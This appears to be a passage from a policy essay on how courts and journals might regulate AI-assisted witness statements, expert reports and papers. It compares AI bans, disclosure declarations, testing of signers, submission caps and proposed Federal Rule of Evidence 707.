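Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* points out that in civil trials a written statement takes the place of the witness's main oral evidence, and that the same rules on coaching apply. Civil courts often have no earlier version of the witness's account, so if AI shaped the statement, there may be nothing to compare it with. The argument for keeping AI out is therefore stronger for the valve operator's statement than it was for the complainant's answers.

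The Council's declaration would not have prevented what happened in *FGD*, even if it had applied to criminal cases. A witness could write her statement unaided, truthfully sign the declaration, and then rehearse with a chatbot the week before trial. May separately said that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence. She warned that in an extreme case a court might have to exclude evidence prepared this way, and that complainants in sexual cases could face more intrusive searches of their phones. She also suggested that the police, prosecutors and the committee for criminal court rules consider regulating AI themselves.

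### A witness who dictates to a tool that tidies

Suppose the valve operator dictates her account on her phone, and the software cleans it up as she speaks. She says, "I turned it, and it was, well, I think it was stiff, stiffer than Tuesday." The screen reads, "When I turned the wheel, it was stiffer than on Tuesday." Removing the stumble hardly matters, but the software also removed "I think," so her statement no longer shows that she was unsure.

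Under the interim proposal, she could not have signed the declaration, because the software rephrased her evidence. Under the final one, whether she could sign depends on whether removing "I think" changed the substance of her evidence. It arguably did, but she might well not notice, and she could then sign in good faith.

In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), the High Court in Leeds faced a similar problem in a family dispute over what should happen to a dead relative's body. The parties had no lawyers in court. The defendant and his former wife said they had written their own statements and then used a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin*, they said it had helped with grammar, spelling and "presentation" without adding, removing or rearranging any words. But correcting grammar usually involves changes of that kind.

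The first drafts were missing, so nobody could see what ChatGPT had changed. According to Reed Smith, the judge also doubted that technically sophisticated witnesses needed a chatbot when ordinary spell-checkers exist. He could not be sure the words were the witnesses' own and treated the statements with caution. CMS reports that the ruling and the Council's consultation have led regulatory bodies to conclude that nobody should use AI to produce witness statements until there is further guidance.

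The judge's caution was fair, but the missing drafts prompted it as much as ChatGPT did. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) advises Australian lawyers who tidy a statement with a chatbot to keep the first draft, in case they have to show that the tool invented nothing. A judge could quickly learn from the original recording, but not from a signed declaration, that the operator had said "I think".

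People without lawyers are the most likely to use a chatbot in this way and the least likely to know they should keep a draft. The Council's working group thought a declaration might at least alert the court, but was reluctant to discourage people from using AI if it helped them bring a case. It left the question open and asked the Council to urgently consider guidance.

### An expert who examined the patient

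An orthopaedic surgeon examines a man who hurt his knee at work and reports that the knee bends to 95 degrees, that it is not swollen, and that it will probably never fully recover. The last statement is an opinion, but the first two are observations, and for those the surgeon is in much the same position as the valve operator.

Suppose an AI scribe drafted the report from a recording of the appointment and included a finding about swelling, which the surgeon never checked for. Fox and colleagues found commercial scribes making this kind of error. The surgeon could fully disclose his use of the scribe and still be attesting to something he did not see.

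The relevant distinction is between observing and reasoning, and an expert may do both. Practice Direction 35 requires English experts to state which facts are within their own knowledge. The declaration for witnesses of fact could apply to those passages, and the expert declaration to everything else. This would be more complicated than one declaration per person, but experts already have to identify those facts.

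There are some practical reasons to be less strict with the surgeon. He probably has notes from the day, and the other side's surgeon can usually examine the same knee. But a knee may heal, and some observations are impossible to repeat, such as how a parent responded to a crying child on the afternoon a social worker visited.

In the family court case *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker instructed as an expert had used Microsoft Copilot for a parenting assessment, for assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and for a further report. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judge found AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give it much weight. An assessment like this combines what the social worker saw and heard with her professional judgment, so a court needs to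 know which of the two Copilot affected, not just that she used it.

### A witness who needs a translator

Translation may be one of the safer uses of AI in a witness statement, even though it affects every English word and so seems to be the most serious breach of the own-words rule. The court rules require anyone who files a statement in a foreign language to file a translation too, and the translator must certify that it is accurate. If a translation turns "the wheel was a little stiff" into "the wheel was stuck", anyone who reads both languages can find the mistake.

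In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council asked whether human translators could use AI if they still signed the certificate, and whether parties could use publicly available machine translation if they named the tool. It thought opponents could check a machine translation by running the original through a public tool themselves. This is a poor check if they use the same tool, because it may well repeat its mistake. A different tool would be better, and a person who speaks both languages would be better still.

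Translation also shows why "own words" cannot be the whole rule. A witness who speaks only Vietnamese has no English words of her own, but she can leave an account in Vietnamese that others can compare with the English. The operator who dictates in English could do the same by keeping the recording. The case for allowing a little tidying of her statement would then be nearly as good as the case for allowing translation.

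### Can a witness know what influenced her?

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers find the word "influencing" unclear, because even routine preparation and research could count. The word might cover an AI-written answer above the operator's search results, or her solicitor's question about a gap that a model had found in the plant's logs, though most people would probably consider both harmless.

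A clearer definition would help with these examples, but not with influence that the witness doesn't notice. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments on opinions suggest that this is a real risk. A witness influenced in this way could honestly sign the Council's declaration and be wrong, and she would be hard to punish because she would not have lied.

A witness can more easily say whether she used AI to write or reword her statement. The interim wording was closer to that question and in this respect probably better. The group understandably concentrated on results, because tools change quickly and a list of forbidden uses would soon be out of date. But a nervous witness with no legal training has to be able to answer the declaration.

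### Solicitors have always shaped statements

A second objection is that lawyers have never met the ideal described by the own-words rule. Lewis Silkin's *Not so smart glasses* (2026) describes a trial in which the judge found that a witness, Mr Jakstys, had lied about using smart glasses. His written statements supposedly complied with Practice Direction 57AC. The judge found them "full of arguments, opinions and submissions" that were not his, on issues of which he often had no personal knowledge. The practice direction did not prevent this, whoever added the material.

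On paper, Practice Direction 57AC does not favour human drafters over AI. The Civil Justice Council observed that a lawyer who finds a better way to express what the witness said would appear to go beyond what the Direction permits, with or without AI. The double standard is worse in the ordinary civil courts, where lawyers do not have to certify how they prepared a statement. A new declaration there would require the operator to say whether a chatbot had influenced her evidence, but not whether her solicitor had.

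The interim report also warned that AI-drafted statements could mislead unless the rules required someone to keep notes or a recording of the interview. The same is true of statements drafted by solicitors, so this objection also supports tighter rules for human drafters.

### What experts do now

More experts are using AI while the rules remain unsettled. For its *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025), the training company Bond Solon questioned 525 experts online in September 2025. One in five had used AI in their role as an expert witness, up from 9.31% a year earlier, according to Kennedys. The surveys are a rough guide, because experts who answer them may not be typical and some may not admit to using AI. The figure also combines different uses, since an expert who has AI transcribe an interview and one who asks it for an opinion would both count.

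Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* reports that 89% of experts in the 2025 survey thought they needed specific guidance on AI. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, published its own guidance on AI in January 2026. At Bond Solon's 2025 conference, the barrister James McCreath told experts to feel free to use AI for a first draft of complex factual material, but to check the detail themselves. "Because you are the expert, the court cares about what you think," he said, as quoted by RICS. His advice suits facts that come from documents, but when a surgeon reports findings on the knee, the court also cares about what the surgeon saw.

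Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, spoke at the same conference a year later, days after the final report. She told experts to start disclosing their use of AI without waiting for a rule, and to discuss any planned use with their solicitors. She saw the main danger as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

So quotes her as including uses that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" an expert's evidence. This goes further than the interim report, which found no reason why experts should necessarily disclose using AI for research or to find material in large sets of documents. Her version is safer because it would cover a search like the one Oreskes's assistant ran.

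Smith expects the new declaration to cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate for it, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. Omitting the tool's name may make some evidence harder to test, because an opponent who wants to repeat an AI-assisted calculation needs to know which model the expert used. Even then, the opponent may get a different answer, as the judge did in *Matter of Weber*.

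Her advice is not binding. But she warned that experts who keep quiet could face searching questions in cross-examination, and the opposing barrister can now ask them why they ignored her advice.

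## What could be required besides a ban or a disclosure?

Courts and journals have at least four other options. They can ignore whether AI was used and punish signers for errors, test whether signers understand their own texts, limit how many texts one person may submit, or drop the human signature and judge the machine's output directly. Testing does the most to show whether an opinion is the signer's own, but it takes time and few signers face it. Punishment works against false citations but doesn't address a correct text that its signer can't defend. Limits mostly help the people who process submissions. US judges drafted Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for judging machine output directly, but decided in May 2026 not to advance it.

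### Responsibility alone

A responsibility-only rule holds the named person answerable for the whole text and doesn't mention AI. Florida's rule on court filings works this way, and so does the English proposal for lawyers' documents. A court with such a rule doesn't have to define AI, detect it, or decide whether a grammar checker counts. Honest signers don't lose trust by disclosing AI use, because the rule doesn't require them to disclose it. A signer faces the same consequences for an error whether it came from a human assistant or a chatbot.

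The rule protects truth and the part of answerability that means bearing the consequences. It works best against hallucinated citations, because anyone can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge found "inaccurate and fictitious" case citations in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge barred the California lawyer who had relied on them from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

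Penalties like this have not stopped the errors. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports more than 200 AI-generated false citations and quotations from legal professionals, although lawyers were responsible for their filings long before chatbots existed. That figure doesn't measure how many lawyers checked their citations because they had read about someone else's fine. Still, most of the lawyers who got caught were probably careless rather than dishonest, and people who don't suspect an error see little reason to look for one.

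Signers also have less reason to check as models improve. Suppose the signer of the 40-statement report from the earlier calculation must pay $10,000 if it contains an error. If 2% of the model's statements are wrong, a check that catches nine in ten errors cuts the risk of paying from 55% to 8%, which is worth nearly $4,800 to the signer. If only 0.2% are wrong, the same check cuts the risk from 8% to 1% and is worth about $700. Even if every remaining error were sure to be found, an expert who charges $475 an hour, as 3M's did in the Watson Grinding case, would then lose money by checking for much more than an hour and a half.

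Checking drafts less as they improve is fine if all that matters is how often reports are true, but it is a problem for a court that wants the expert to have thought about the case.

A responsibility-only rule does not penalize the valve engineer who uploads her photographs, signs the model's explanation and checks every reference, if the explanation is right. It also does not penalize the four researchers whose model attributed the falls to chance, if chance was the cause. An English court could in principle still punish the engineer for declaring that the opinions were her own, but nobody will find out that they were the model's unless someone questions her.

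### Testing the signer

In testing, a lawyer, judge or editor asks signers to explain and defend the text without help. This directly protects the ability to explain, which is the other part of answerability, and gives good evidence about ownership.

Such questions exposed the experts in *Numatics* and *Matter of Weber*, who could not explain parts of their own work. In *Ferlito* the expert's answers satisfied the judge, so questioning can also clear someone who used AI. These are only a few cases, and we don't know how many experts bluffed successfully.

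A good test has to go beyond the text. If a lawyer asks the engineer why the stem broke, she can recite her report. It is harder to prepare for being asked to interpret a photograph of a different broken stem, or to say which finding would have changed her mind. Someone who has only memorised a model's argument is likely to struggle with both.

Testing is less effective at showing how an expert reached her opinion. An engineer who signed first and studied the stem afterwards might understand her opinion well enough to answer every technical question, even though she had given the court a false account of her method. Her laboratory notes or the dates on her photographs would be better evidence of how she worked. Testing is also less useful for the valve operator, because she could sincerely defend a memory that a draft had changed.

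Most lawsuits settle, so most experts are never cross-examined at trial. In the United States, the other side can question an expert at a deposition before trial, as lawyers did in *Numatics*, *Fox* and *Khoury*. English civil courts have no routine equivalent. A party there may send the other side's expert written questions, but normally only once and only to clarify the report. An expert who used a chatbot to write the report could also use it to answer those questions.

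Journals have the same weakness, since peer reviewers put their questions in writing and authors have weeks to reply. *JAMA*'s ban on AI-assisted replies to editors relies on authors' honesty. A short video call would be harder to fake, and might not take much time. If a journal publishes 500 papers a year, and an editor spends an hour preparing questions for each and 20 minutes asking them, the calls would take about 670 hours, or roughly four months of one person's work. If the journal picked one paper in ten at random, it would need about 67 hours, and an author who published ten papers there would still have a 65% chance of at least one call.

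Live questioning would be unfair to some people. A researcher who writes in a second language may understand a paper well but explain it badly on a call, while a fluent guest author does well. An interpreter or supervised written answers would help, but would cost more. The journal would also have to let co-authors answer for the parts they worked on, because a clinician doesn't need to be able to defend the statistics.

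Courts could instead save the most searching tests for suspicious cases. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's working draft of a Federal Rule of Evidence on deepfakes, which takes this approach. A party who claims that an item is an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. A court could similarly order a special hearing, or demand an expert's prompts, only after an opponent showed some reason to think that a model had supplied the opinion.

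That would spare honest experts a good deal of expense. But Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, asked the committee how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Her objection applies equally to an AI-drafted report with no visible mistakes. Random testing avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone first suspecting a report.

### Limits on how much one person may sign

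On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month on its website, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

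The US National Institutes of Health had already limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six grant applications per calendar year in the same notice that restricted AI-written proposals from September 2025.

Both limits protect the four promises only indirectly. An editor learns nothing about a paper from knowing that its author submitted only one other that month, but people who may sign fewer texts have more time to check each one and more reason to save their signatures for good work. A limit also makes signatures scarcer, which matters now that a draft takes almost no effort to produce.

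But a chatbot can write two papers in an afternoon, and a researcher who signs both without reading them still complies with the cap. The arXiv limit applies to submitters, so members of a team can presumably take turns submitting, and a guest author could still appear on many papers that other people submit. NIH's limit is harder to avoid because it applies to the scientist who leads the project. Both limits can hurt honest, productive researchers, such as the head of a large laboratory with several papers ready at once.

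arXiv's cap on submissions per author had a disappointing first result. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), in Times Higher Education, reports that submissions rose about 4% from September to October, to a then-record 42,152. One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have risen further without it. The cap also does little to limit the total if most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers each.

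Courts don't appear to limit how many reports an expert may sign. US experts must list the cases in which they testified during the previous four years, which could expose an implausible workload. The list leaves out reports in cases that settled before the expert testified, so an expert who signs dozens of AI-drafted reports a year might list very few cases.

### Judging the machine directly

A court could let a party offer a model's output as evidence without a human signer, which the other three options all require. The court would then decide whether the output is reliable enough to use.

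This already works where someone can check the output completely. A mathematician who runs a proof through a checking program such as Lean doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. No program can similarly verify that a valve stem failed from fatigue.

Proposed Rule 707 is meant to fill a gap in the existing rules for these harder cases. If a testifying expert uses AI to reach an opinion, the judge applies Rule 702, the reliability test for expert testimony. But suppose the valve manufacturer's lawyer feeds photographs of the stem into a model and has a paralegal present the printout. The paralegal offers no opinion, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a certificate, but the certificate establishes only that the printout came from the model.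 The rule against hearsay probably doesn't help either, because its usual remedy is cross-examination, which isn't possible with a model.

The committee published its first draft in August 2025. The draft would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

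This would also stop lawyers from avoiding the rules on experts. If judges exclude experts who sign reasoning they can't defend, a lawyer may be tempted to leave out the expert and offer the reasoning alone. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues for the proposed rule on the grounds that AI output often functions like expert testimony and that parties should not be able to use it to bypass the safeguards for human experts.

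### Why the rule stalled

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. About half supported some version of the draft rule, three without reservation and 27 with changes. Another 27 opposed it.

Many objected to the draft's scope. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that "machine-generated" also covers technology that isn't AI, and argued that the draft would encourage unreliable evidence. The American Association for Justice, a national bar association, also thought it too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) also raises the concern of satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the evidence that take up time and money.

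Others doubted that the problem exists. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department wrote that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) called the committee's examples improbable, partly because it would be risky for a party to offer such technical evidence without an expert.

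Federal defenders, who represent people accused of federal crimes, disagreed. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, told the committee that such evidence was already reaching their cases. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. She thought that a plain copy might need no expert, but that an AI tool used to find patterns or infer relationships in the contents does an expert's work.

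Prosecutors want to use such tools and defenders have to answer them, so both have an interest here, but Owens's distinction is still a good one. If the Justice Department is right that parties almost never offer AI opinions without an expert, a narrow rule against doing so would do little harm. The stronger objection is that many ordinary forensic tools now mix AI with other software, so lawyers could end up arguing about which tools the rule covers.

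The committee redrafted the rule to address some of these criticisms. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It also spells out Rule 702's four requirements (helpfulness, sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods) instead of referring to them.

The party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice. It would ordinarily have to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The accompanying note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

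On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send this version out for comment. It chose to hear first from AI specialists and practising lawyers at a conference set for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The conference agenda also included deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), published the day after the conference's planned date, reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta about fake evidence and notes that only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge.

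The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on Rule 707 since then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, slow rule-making and how to define AI.

### What a court would gain and lose

A court that judges a machine's output by the machine's record is treating it as an engineer treats a pressure gauge that has given accurate readings for years. For the valve, someone would have to test the model on broken stems whose cause of failure is already known. Even if the model made no mistakes in 100 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The test stems would have to resemble the one in the case, and the results would be less relevant if the developer later updated the model.

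The committee's note lists similar checks. Judges would consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output. A general chatbot would often fail the reproducibility check, as Copilot did in *Weber*.

These checks protect truth and replace the signer's account of her method with evidence about the system's. Ownership disappears because the opinion doesn't belong to anyone, and most answerability disappears too. The note acknowledges that the inability to cross-examine "is a concern" and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. An opponent could still challenge the output with studies, its own expert, or contradictory answers from the same system.

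Under the redraft, a human witness would usually still be needed, but that witness would vouch for the system and need not have an opinion about why the stem broke. This may be enough for a narrow tool with a long record, such as a program that compares two images. It is a poor substitute for an engineer who has examined the stem, and it can't replace the operator at all, because the operator's testimony depends on having been on shift that night.

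### The six options compared

The table assumes that signers mostly comply, which is generous to bans and disclosure rules given their results so far.

| Safeguard | Truth | Ownership | Method | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility alone | Good for errors that others can find | Weak | Weak | Penalties, but no test of whether the signer can explain |
| Testing the signer | Some, if questions expose an error | Good for experts and authors, weaker for memories | Some, especially with notes | Good |
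| Submission limits | Slight | Slight | Slight | None |
| Judging the machine directly | Good if tests match the case | None | Covers the system's method, not a person's | Weak |
| Ban with negative declaration | Prevents a model's errors, not a person's | Good against AI, none against human drafters | Some | Adds a penalty for a false declaration |
| Disclosure | Indirect | Reveals a problem without fixing it | Good with prompts and drafts, poor with one line | Gives opponents something to ask about |
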